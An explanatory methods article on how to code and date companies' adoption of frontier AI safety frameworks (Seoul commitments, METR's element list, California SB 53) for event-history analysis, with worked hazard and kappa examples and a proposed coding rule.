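# Coding the adoption of frontier AI safety frameworks for event-history analysis

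## Frontier safety frameworks and the basics of event-history analysis

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. A typical framework names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and explains how the company will test for them. It also sets out what the company will do if a model has them: tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), safeguards against misuse or, in the worst case, a halt. Companies give these policies different titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment.

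Anthropic published its frontier safety framework in September 2023. Most of the companies that followed waited until 2025, and several that had promised a framework in writing still had none at the end of that year. Possible explanations for these differences include a company's size, its home country, its rivals' adoption of frameworks and an upcoming law. Researchers can compare such explanations using event-history analysis, also called survival analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying whether and when an event happens to each unit. But they need a table that gives every company either an adoption date or a stated reason for lacking one, and filling it in takes a surprising amount of judgement.

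### From a voluntary idea to a legal duty

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the concept to 2023 and the first policy to September of that year. That policy was version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since reached version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023.

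Governments took up the idea the following spring. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, if it had not already done so. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates that summit to 10 and 11 February 2025, so 10 February is the natural deadline. The same paper mentions a parallel promise by 17 Chinese developers to build their own risk management mechanisms.

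Four companies joined the list of signatories three days before the promise fell due, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the text, records an addition on 7 February 2025. The news service MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024) counted four companies with a published framework. By December 2025, METR counted twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments. Of the other eight signatories, the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute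 and Zhipu AI. It listed IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework concerned on-device AI.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that 12 companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025. These cannot all be first adoptions, since four companies had already published frameworks by September 2024, but the count is easy to misread that way.

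Legal duties took effect in the second half of 2025. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) puts the start of enforcement one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, but the first commitment in its Safety and Security chapter is to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework".

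California went further and made frameworks a legal requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, and DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

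Two more states have followed (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026) reports that developers must register in New York by 1 January 2027 and that the Illinois law takes effect that year.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as the American and European compliance dates approached, which suggests that the companies were responding to the law. They may next lose some control over drafting. In November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations, not yet law, under which the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. A framework from 2023 and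 one from 2026 may therefore look alike but record different decisions, because the first was adopted voluntarily and the second to comply with a statute.

### What the Seoul commitments ask for

The Seoul text is the closest thing to a common definition of a safety framework from the voluntary period. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has an introduction and eight numbered paragraphs. In the introduction, signatories promise to follow the commitments and to show how they have done so "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks". The numbered paragraphs describe what a signatory will do.

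Companies have a general duty to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment. Under paragraph II, they should also set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. It may define a threshold by the model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed it.

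Paragraph III covers how the company will find and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds, such as changes to the model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. Paragraph IV asks for explicit processes to follow if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. It also contains the strongest promise, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. Paragraphs V and VI cover continued investment in the company's ability to do these things and the assignment of internal roles and resources.

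The last two paragraphs cover transparency. Companies will report publicly on how they carry out all of this, except for details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They will share more with trusted actors such as their home governments. They will also explain what role outsiders, such as governments, academics and the public, play in assessing the risks and the framework.

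The text does not specify how many of these elements a document must contain to fulfil the promise to publish. A strict reader can require thresholds, mitigations and halting conditions, because the framework is supposed to demonstrate compliance with all eight paragraphs, while a lenient reader can accept any published safety framework about severe risks, because the introduction literally requires nothing more. The wording supports both readings, and the number of adopters depends on which one the coder chooses.

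The definition of frontier AI causes a different problem. The text reserves the term for very capable general-purpose models and systems that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as "the most advanced models". This standard moves, so a company can fall below it when a rival releases a better model. It is doubtful that all sixteen original signatories had a model of that class on the day they signed. California's law uses a fixed amount of computing instead. The two definitions cover different companies, so researchers studying adoption must decide which companies to track before they can say that any of them is late.

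### Units, clocks, hazards and survival

Event-history analysis starts with choosing a unit, an event and a clock. The unit is whatever can experience the event, here a company. The event is a change that happens at a particular time. Here it is the adoption event, the dated act that a study counts as a company's first adoption of a framework. The clock measures how long each unit has gone without the event, so it needs a starting point and a time scale, such as months since September 2023.

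The risk set is the group of companies that, at a given moment, could still adopt a framework for the first time. A company leaves the risk set when it adopts. The hazard is the probability that a company still in the risk set adopts in a given period. Berry and Berry (1990), in *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations*, define both terms this way for models that divide time into separate periods. Separate periods are easier to follow than continuous time, where the hazard is a rate instead of a probability.

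Let T be the period in which a company adopts. The hazard in period t is

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

where the vertical bar means "given that". It is the chance of adopting in period t, given that the company had not adopted before t. The survival function S(t) is the probability that a company still has no framework at the end of period t. ("Survival" is a leftover from medical studies in which the event was death.) To reach the end of period t without adopting, a company has to get through every period up to then, and its chance of getting through each one is 1 minus the hazard. So

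S(t) = P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

An invented example has five companies, A to E, and four half-year periods. A publishes a framework in period 1, B in period 3 and C in period 4. D has published nothing by the end of period 2, when the researcher's archive stops covering the company. E has published nothing by the end of period 4.

| Period | Risk set | Adopts | Hazard h(t) | Survival S(t) |
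|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | A | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | none | 0/4 = 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | B, C, E | B | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 4 | C, E | C | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.27 |

The last figure is 0.80 × 1 × 0.67 × 0.50, or about 0.27. On this estimate 73% of companies adopt within two years.

The hazard rises from 0.20 to 0.50, because one adoption among two remaining companies is a larger share than one among five. Someone who plotted only the number of adoptions per period would see one, none, one and one, and might conclude that interest was flat.

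The estimated share of adopters depends on how the researcher treats Company D. It is three in five, or 60%, if D is counted as never adopting, and three in four, or 75%, if D is deleted. The first treatment counts two unobserved periods as refusals, while the second discards two periods in which D was at risk and did not adopt. The table includes D only for the periods in which there is information about it. That is fair only if D, once it was no longer observed, was about as likely to adopt as the companies that still were. If the archive stopped covering D because D had stopped taking safety seriously, the table's estimate of 73% is too high.

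Right censoring occurs when observation ends before a company has adopted a framework, so the researcher has only a lower bound on its waiting time. Interval censoring occurs when the researcher knows only that adoption happened between two dates. Left truncation, also called delayed entry, occurs when a company comes under observation only after its waiting time has begun, so the researcher would have missed any earlier adoption.

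Framework data contain right-censoring, interval-censoring and left truncation. Mistral AI was right-censored in METR's list of December 2025. If a document is absent from one archived copy of a company's website and present in the next, its publication date is interval-censored. If the clock starts in September 2023, a dataset that follows companies only from the Seoul announcement, eight months later, is left-truncated.

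### Why a single yes or no is not enough

The obvious alternative is to pick a date, record whether each company has a framework, and compare the two groups. But the comparison depends heavily on the date. In September 2024, three of the sixteen original Seoul signatories (19%) had a framework, based on *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, which covers those three and Magic, a later signatory. By METR's count, ten of the sixteen (63%) had one in December 2025.

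A researcher at the earlier date would ask what distinguished Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from everyone else. A researcher at the later date would ask what distinguished the ten companies that had published from the six that had not. Anthropic, which devised its policy without a deadline, would then be coded the same as companies that published more than a year later after publicly promising to do so.

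The same counts fit into an event history if one takes both at face value and treats all sixteen as at risk from September 2023. In the first interval, to September 2024, 3 of 16 adopted, a hazard of 0.19. In the second, to December 2025, 7 of the remaining 13 adopted, a hazard of 0.54. The survival function ends at 0.81 × 0.46, or 0.375, the share that had not adopted (6 of 16). The event history keeps the information in the yes-or-no comparison and adds a rise in the hazard to explain.

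The second interval is three months longer, but that explains little of the jump. This interval also contains the Paris deadline, the start of the European rules and the signing of the California law. Researchers cannot separate the effects of these events with only two intervals, but they might be able to with exact adoption dates.

Berry and Berry made a more general objection when they brought the method to the study of American state policy. A researcher who makes a comparison at one date must choose a year in which to measure the characteristics that are supposed to explain adoption. Because a cause has to come before its effect, the only logical choice is the time of the first adoption, so late adoptions are explained by what the adopters were like long before. The comparison also cannot test the effect of anything that changes from year to year, such as whether an election is near.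 The gap could be decades for states and is two or three years for AI companies, but in this industry that is long enough for revenues, models and legal duties to change a great deal.

Event-history data avoid the problem because each company contributes one row for every period in which it is at risk, and each row can hold that period's own values. The outcome column is 0 until the company adopts and 1 in the period when it does, after which the company has no more rows. The five invented companies produce 14 rows, three of them with a 1. Another column can record how many rivals had adopted by that period, which lets researchers look for diffusion, where one actor's adoption changes the chance that others adopt. Including the company's own characteristics in the same model makes researchers less likely to mistake similar companies acting alike for companies copying each other, although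 characteristics that nobody has measured can still mislead them.

Berry and Berry applied this to state lotteries in the 48 contiguous states from 1964 to 1986. A state was more likely to adopt a lottery in an election year and when more of its neighbours already had one. For a typical state with poor finances in an election year, the predicted probability rose from 0.021 when no neighbouring state had a lottery to 0.300 when six did. They found clear effects even though only about 3% of their state-years contained an adoption. However, they had about 900 rows and more than twice as many adoptions as there are published frameworks in METR's count.

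The approach spread quickly. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) credit it with speeding up a shift from ranking states by their general innovativeness to explaining the adoption of individual policies. Lutter's *The adoption of lotteries in the United States, 1964* later re-examined lottery adoption with data up to 2007 and found that social legitimacy mattered alongside money, politics and competition between neighbouring states.

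There seems to be no published event-history study of the adoption of frontier safety frameworks. Two searches, one of the web and one of a preprint archive, found none, but they were too limited to rule one out. The research they did find concerns the frameworks' content. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers can use such work to assess how much a framework commits its company to. But it covers only companies that have published a framework, so it has no rows for the months before they published or for companies that never have.

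## Deciding which documents count as a framework

Before dating a company's first framework, a researcher has to decide which documents qualify. Four rules are plausible. A self-label rule counts any document the company presents as its safety framework. A listing rule counts any document an outside body, such as METR, has listed. An element rule counts documents that contain particular parts, such as thresholds. A legal rule counts documents that meet the definition in a statute or an official code.

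The rules differ in validity (how well the coded event matches the act the study tries to explain) and in replicability (whether a second coder would assign the same codes). They also differ in how much credit they give to symbolic documents, which companies publish to look responsible without changing much about how they work. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* uses "safety washing" to describe companies overstating how good their frameworks are, and adds that the public may struggle to notice this without outside checks.

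### The case for each rule

The self-label rule is easy to apply and suits a study of why companies want to be seen to have a framework, but titles are a poor guide. Nine of the twelve policies on METR's list have the word "framework" in their titles. The exceptions are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Magic's AGI Readiness Policy and Nvidia's Frontier AI Risk Assessment. A coder who searched titles for the word would miss Anthropic, which started the practice, and include Samsung, whose AI Safety Framework is about consumer electronics. Coders therefore have to accept synonyms, and they may not agree on which ones. Because the rule tests only the label, it also treats symbolic documents the same as substantive ones.

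A listing rule relies on reading that specialists have already done, and any two coders who open the same archived list will agree. The difficulty is choosing the list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, put the number of firms with frameworks at "more than a dozen" in June 2025 in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). METR counted twelve six months later. The Forum may only have been writing loosely, but it has an interest in a high count, since its members are developers and it reported that all of them had a framework. METR has no such interest, but its list gives one-line reasons for leaving out IBM and Samsung and no general criterion, so coders cannot extend its judgement to a company it has not considered. METR also warns that indexing a document does not endorse its substance, so using the list as a test of seriousness goes beyond what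 METR claims for it.

The element rule comes closest to the idea of a framework as a policy that constrains its author. Definitions of the required elements vary. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* lists two: the company specifies in advance when it would be too dangerous to continue without further safety measures, and it commits to apply those measures or stop. The Frontier Model Forum describes much the same "if-then" structure, in which one threshold triggers closer scrutiny and another determines whether the company may go ahead. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* lists four elements (risk identification, assessment, mitigation and governance), and METR lists nine. A document with little substance is less likely to pass such a test, but someone has to read every document and make judgements that others may not share.

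A legal rule uses lawmakers' wording to define a framework. California's statute defines a framework broadly, then lists what the company must describe. In the passages that METR reproduces, the list includes thresholds, mitigations, the review of both before deployment, and the use of third parties. The European code of practice is stricter. It calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allows signatories to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. A policy with no condition for halting development, such as Amazon's as METR reads it, fits the Californian text more easily than the European one.

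The wording of a legal definition is public, and regulators' decisions may eventually settle hard cases. But applying a 2025 definition to a 2023 document is anachronistic, and a company that writes a document to comply with a statute may not have chosen to adopt anything. The Californian definition could also include symbolic documents, because a company can describe its approach to thresholds without promising much.

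### Counting with METR's nine elements

METR's comparison of the twelve policies, in its December 2025 version, makes it possible to try out the element rule. The nine elements are:

- capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards
- security for model weights
- mitigations at deployment
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
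- full capability elicitation, which means testing a model in ways that bring out everything it can do
- the timing and frequency of evaluations
- accountability, such as internal oversight and outside scrutiny
- a procedure for updating the policy

METR marks each element as present or absent in each policy. Adding requirements one at a time shrinks the list.

| Requirement | Policies left | Companies lost |
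|---|---|---|
| Listed by METR | 12 | |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Thresholds and conditions for halting deployment | 8 | Magic |
| All nine elements | 6 | Amazon, xAI |

The remaining six are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, so half of the listed policies are complete by METR's standard. Amazon's policy falls short only because METR finds no condition for halting development. xAI's policy also lacks this condition, along with full elicitation and a timetable for evaluations.

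Three elements do not help decide which policies count, since every policy on the list has deployment mitigations, accountability measures and an update procedure. Most of the selection depends on the halting conditions. A rule that requires "thresholds and a halting condition" is ambiguous about which kind of halt it means. Nine policies qualify if either kind is enough, eight if the halt must concern deployment, seven if it must concern development and six if the policy needs both. Whether Magic qualifies depends only on this detail, because its policy has a condition for halting development but, according to METR, none for halting deployment.

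The present-or-absent codes also hide large differences in strength. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Google DeepMind gives examples of when it would consider a dangerous capability acceptable, which implies that it would otherwise stop. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks". Nvidia refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR credits all four companies with a condition for halting development. A coder who required an explicit promise might reject Google DeepMind's wording on both kinds of halt, which would reduce the count of eight to seven and the count of six to five, and remove one of the three earliest adopters among the Seoul signatories.

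Two coders can count the same number of policies with an element but disagree about which policies have it. METR counts xAI as having capability thresholds. xAI's policy sets limits on test results after safeguards are in place, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry. A coder who took "capability" literally could say that this measures safeguards and mark the element absent. The same coder might credit Nvidia with a threshold, because it assigns every model a risk score from 1 to 5 and puts models with a wide variety of undefined capabilities in the top class. That coder would then report nine policies with thresholds, as METR does, but with Nvidia in place of xAI.

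They would agree on 10 of the 12 documents, or 83%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders disagree on two of the 12 documents, so their observed agreement is 10/12, or 0.833. Each coder classes 9 documents as frameworks and 3 as not, so chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.625. Kappa is (0.833 − 0.625) / 0.375, or about 0.56, which is moderate agreement at best. With so few documents, two disagreements are enough to lower kappa this far, so a researcher should publish the sentence each code is based on as well as kappa.

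A bigger problem with using these codes for first adoptions is that METR coded the versions in force when it updated the comparison. For Anthropic, that was version 2.2 of May 2025, the third revision since 2023. METR's March 2025 edition used OpenAI's beta version and Google DeepMind's version 2.0, while the December edition used OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. A company that first published a thin document and added thresholds later could therefore be coded as having had thresholds from the start.

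The risk is concentrated in a few companies. METR's December 2025 list gives a date of last update for only four companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The August 2024 edition covered the first three before their major revisions, and according to METR's summary, those earlier versions also contained all nine elements. That leaves xAI, whose earlier draft needs separate coding. However, the list may have missed less publicized revisions, such as one by Nvidia, whose current text applies only from August 2025.

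Anyone starting now has more revisions to deal with. METR lists four further versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, plus the current 3.4. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds a third risk domain, loss of control, to the two in the policy that METR coded. The coder should work from archived first versions and check the results against METR's codes.

### Borderline documents

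Coders are most likely to disagree about the documents below. To qualify in the element column, a document must have a threshold and either kind of halting condition. The legal column uses California's text because the European code is stricter.

| Document | Self-label | METR's list | Elements | Legal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's governance summary | Yes | No | No | No |
| Samsung's on-device framework | Yes | No | No | No |
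| Cohere's framework | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia's risk assessment | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Pre-Bletchley policies of Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | Yes, if "policy" is enough | No | No | Doubtful |
| OpenAI's pre-Bletchley text | No | No | No | No |
| Joint commitments of Chinese developers | No | No | No | No |

IBM's *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) is a web post from 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline. Its subtitle is "IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework", and IBM presents it as aligned with the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments. The post describes IBM's existing ethics principles, internal governance programme, guide to using its Granite models and many partnerships. It sets no threshold for severe risk and includes no plan for what IBM would do if a model crossed one. It passes the self-label rule but fails the others. A study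 of how companies respond to a deadline might still record the post, because IBM evidently felt that it had to publish something.

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is five pages long and covers AI that runs on consumer devices. Samsung describes how it checks data, tests models for toxicity, bias and truthfulness, and uses red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Samsung also says that developers may retrain a model or choose a safer one when tests reveal a problem. These are real procedures, but the document does not deal with weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. It is a safety framework in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside the subject of the Seoul promise. Samsung's *AI Ethics* page still carried it in June 2026, so no later document had replaced it.

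**Cohere** is the hardest case. Cohere (2025) announced its framework on 11 February 2025 and linked it to Seoul, but added that it was "not focused on speculative risks". The detailed, 19-page framework describes how other developers set thresholds for catastrophic risks and explains why Cohere does not. It argues that research on those risks is immature and that studies of biological risk ignore most of the steps between getting information and causing harm. Cohere concentrates instead on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", such as discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

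Under what Cohere calls its "bright line", a model is ready for launch when tests show no significant regression from earlier models. This test could stop a release, but it isn't a capability threshold. A new model that refused harmful requests as reliably as its predecessor would pass even if it had learned to help with a biological weapon. METR and the Frontier Model Forum both list Cohere's document, although the Forum's own report describes frameworks as typically focused on severe, irreversible risks and as setting clear thresholds for pausing. The document therefore counts as a framework under the listing rule but not under the element rule.

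**Nvidia.** METR groups Nvidia with Cohere because both emphasise risks in particular domains of use rather than catastrophic risk alone. Nvidia's document is closer to a typical framework, however. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the hazards of frontier models, along with manipulation and large-scale discrimination. It scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection. A frontier model would fall in the highest risk class and need approval from an independent committee. Nvidia does not commit to stopping at any score, and the document mentions pausing development without tying it to a level of risk.

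Nvidia also states that it is not currently developing frontier models, which it defines as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The Seoul text also includes models that match them. Adoption therefore requires little of Nvidia for now, but this is no reason to exclude its document. METR notes that other companies without frontier models have made commitments that take effect only as their models approach the frontier. The document would probably count as a framework under California's broad definition, but it is doubtful under the full list of contents because it lacks a capability threshold.

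Before the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to outline their policies in nine areas. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) lists seven developers: Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* lists all of these except Inflection as having published policies. A listing rule based on that announcement would produce six adopters before the summit began, while METR's list has only Anthropic by then.

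There is a case for counting these texts, since they were public and answered a government's request. One of the nine areas was "responsible capability scaling", which the government described as a framework for managing risk as companies build more capable systems. But a company can discuss the other areas, such as model evaluations, information sharing and security controls, at length without having a framework. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published alongside these texts, described good practice without requiring it.

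In retrospect, specialists did not treat the outlines as frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* mentions a review that scored each company's statement against 42 safety practices, but counts only four companies as having frameworks in September 2024, not including Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. The self-label rule cannot easily exclude the outlines, because it has to accept the word "policy" to include Anthropic, and the companies were answering a request for safety policies. Counting the outlines makes the adoption dates of Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at least eleven months earlier.

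OpenAI's text is a simpler case. OpenAI (2023), published on 26 October 2023, described a Preparedness Framework that was still in development, which it also called a "risk-informed development policy". This text does not count as a framework because it was only a plan to write one, and OpenAI published the actual framework in December. Magic's policy is harder to classify. It also leaves most of its evaluations and mitigations for later, but it commits Magic to halting further development if a model scores above 50% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench before the evaluations are ready.

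Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai), signed joint AI safety commitments in 2024. As *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* reports, they promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to manage risk throughout a system's life. These commitments closely resemble the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised to set baselines, but each company would still have to publish its own.

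Counting the signatures as adoptions would raise the number of adopters from METR's twelve to 29. Of these, 17 (59%) would share a single adoption date, and in a diffusion model, one coordinated signing could look like rapid imitation. But American developers invented the company-specific framework, and a study that left out the joint commitments altogether would describe Chinese companies as inactive when some of them acted collectively. The sensible course is to record the joint commitments as a separate event, in the same way as a Seoul signature. Z.ai would then be coded as having signed both sets of commitments but not as having adopted a framework.

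### How the rule changes the hazard

The earlier hazard calculation for the sixteen original Seoul signatories used METR's list, and other rules give different results. The table assumes that Samsung's undated document belongs to the later interval and that xAI's first version would receive the same codes as its current one.

| Rule | Adopters by December 2025 | Hazard to September 2024 | Hazard to December 2025 |
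|---|---|---|---|
| Self-label, including pre-Bletchley policies | 12 | 6/16 = 0.38 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| Self-label, excluding them | 12 | 3/16 = 0.19 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| METR's list | 10 | 3/16 = 0.19 | 7/13 = 0.54 |
| Thresholds and halting of deployment | 8 | 3/16 = 0.19 | 5/13 = 0.38 |
| All nine elements | 6 | 3/16 = 0.19 | 3/13 = 0.23 |

Under the self-label rule without the Bletchley texts, the hazard is almost four times as high in the later interval. Under the nine-element rule, the strictest, there are three adopters in each interval and the hazard barely rises. That small rise disappears after adjusting for the later interval's three extra months, with the hazard at about 0.015 per month in both. A researcher using the self-label rule would therefore try to explain a surge around the Paris deadline that does not appear under the strictest rule.

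Both could be right, because the deadline may have prompted companies to publish many documents without making them much more likely to adopt a full policy. Three to nine adoptions in an interval are too few to settle the matter, but the figures are a good reason to report the analysis under more than one rule.

### Whether a weak policy keeps the promise

Some frameworks contain thresholds and commitments but attach conditions to them. Meta's 2025 framework promised certain security protections only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google DeepMind's February 2025 version said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Critics asked at the time whether policies like these fulfil the Seoul commitments.

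The case against counting these documents rests on the strict reading of the Seoul text, under which a framework must show that the company meets the numbered commitments. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, where they argue that companies must determine and disclose thresholds to fulfil the commitments. A company that will keep to its limits only if its rivals do has not really said what it will do. On this reading, coding it as an adopter would count the kind of symbolic document that the study should screen out.

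The case for counting them starts from the lenient reading of the promise to publish. The Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, also allows companies' approaches to "evolve" with the science if they explain the changes publicly. A condition about rivals can also reflect a considered view of risk. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, so some developers judge a model by the risk it adds to what is already available. The Forum concedes that this approach carries a danger it calls "risk creep," in which each developer takes the current level of risk as its baseline and the level gradually rises.

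Cohere defends its omission of thresholds for catastrophic risk differently, arguing that the evidence does not yet support them and that leaving them out is more honest. That may be a reasonable position on the science, but it is harder to reconcile with the commitment to "set out thresholds" that Cohere had signed nine months earlier.

The critics are right to exclude documents that lack a threshold or any consequence for crossing it, because these features distinguish frameworks from ordinary corporate governance. A document with a hedged threshold should still be coded as a framework, though a weak one. Excluding every policy with an escape clause would also remove Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on their 2025 wording, and possibly others, leaving too few adoptions to analyse. Compliance and framework quality each need their own variable. A minimum score from SaferAI, a non-profit that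 grades frameworks, would therefore be a poor definition of adoption, because it measures quality.

### A coding rule

The rule below requires a threshold and a condition for halting either development or deployment, because the Seoul text refers to not developing "or" deploying a model. Under METR's coding, nine policies qualify: the six with all nine elements plus those of Magic, Amazon and xAI. Coders are most likely to disagree about Naver. It says that AI systems for special purposes that need safety guardrails should not be deployed, and a generous coder could read this as a threshold.

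1. Count a document only if a single company has published it in full as a policy that it follows. Exclude joint commitments, summaries of other policies and announcements of a policy still to come.
2. The document must cover at least one of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; or loss of control over AI, including AI that automates its own development.
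3. It must state at least one threshold for such a risk, defined by what a model can do, by the estimated risk or by how well safeguards perform in tests. A general promise to manage risk does not count, and neither does a comparison with the company's own earlier models.
4. It must tie that threshold to a halt, so that the company withholds deployment or stops development if its mitigations are inadequate. Conditions that a model has to meet before the company proceeds are sufficient. Record exceptions and escape clauses in a separate column, and do not exclude a document because of them.
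5. Code the earliest archived version, and copy out the sentence that satisfies each of points 2 to 4. If there is no such sentence, the document does not count.
6. Two people code every document separately. Where they still disagree after comparing sentences, mark the document "unclear" and run the analysis both with and without it.
7. Record in another column whether METR lists the document, and repeat the analysis with METR's list as the rule.

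## Setting the date of adoption

A company can promise a framework, draft it, approve it, publish it and put it into force on five different days. Researchers have to choose one of those days as the adoption date before they can say how long the company took to adopt the framework. Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its policy and put it into force on the same day, 19 September 2023, so the choice between those two dates makes no difference. For xAI, however, the possible dates are more than six months apart and fall on both sides of the Paris deadline.

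### What each date measures

| Date | Example | What it can help explain |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | OpenAI's statement of October 2023 that a framework was in development | Why companies commit themselves in public |
| Draft | xAI's first draft, February 2025 | Whether a deadline makes companies publish something |
| Board approval | Anthropic's, on an undisclosed day | Why a company's leaders decide to act |
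| Public release | Google DeepMind's announcement, 17 May 2024 | Whether companies respond to rivals or public pressure |
| Effective date | Anthropic's version 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Whether a framework changes how a company works |
| Full implementation | Google DeepMind's target of early 2025 | Whether a company carries out what it published |
| Printed date | "Last updated: August 20, 2025" on xAI's final version | Nothing by itself, but it is evidence for another date |
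| First archived copy | A saved copy of a company's web page | Nothing by itself, but it gives the latest possible release date |

A study of diffusion needs the public release date, because rivals can respond to a framework only once they know about it. A study of why company leaders adopt frameworks would ideally use the date of the internal decision, but companies may not disclose it. For example, Anthropic (2023) announced that its board had formally approved the policy but did not give the date of the vote. The effective date is better for studying whether frameworks change how companies build and release models, since staff do not have to follow a policy before it takes effect.

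Political scientists face a similar choice with state laws, which often take effect months after a governor signs them. The State Policy Innovation and Diffusion (SPID) database lists a single adoption year for each American state and policy. It pools data from many earlier studies, so users need to check the original source to learn whether a year refers to enactment or to taking effect. California's Senate Bill 53 would be a 2025 adoption by its signing date and a 2026 adoption by its effective date. The enactment date is usually better for explaining why a state acted, and the effective date for measuring what the law did.

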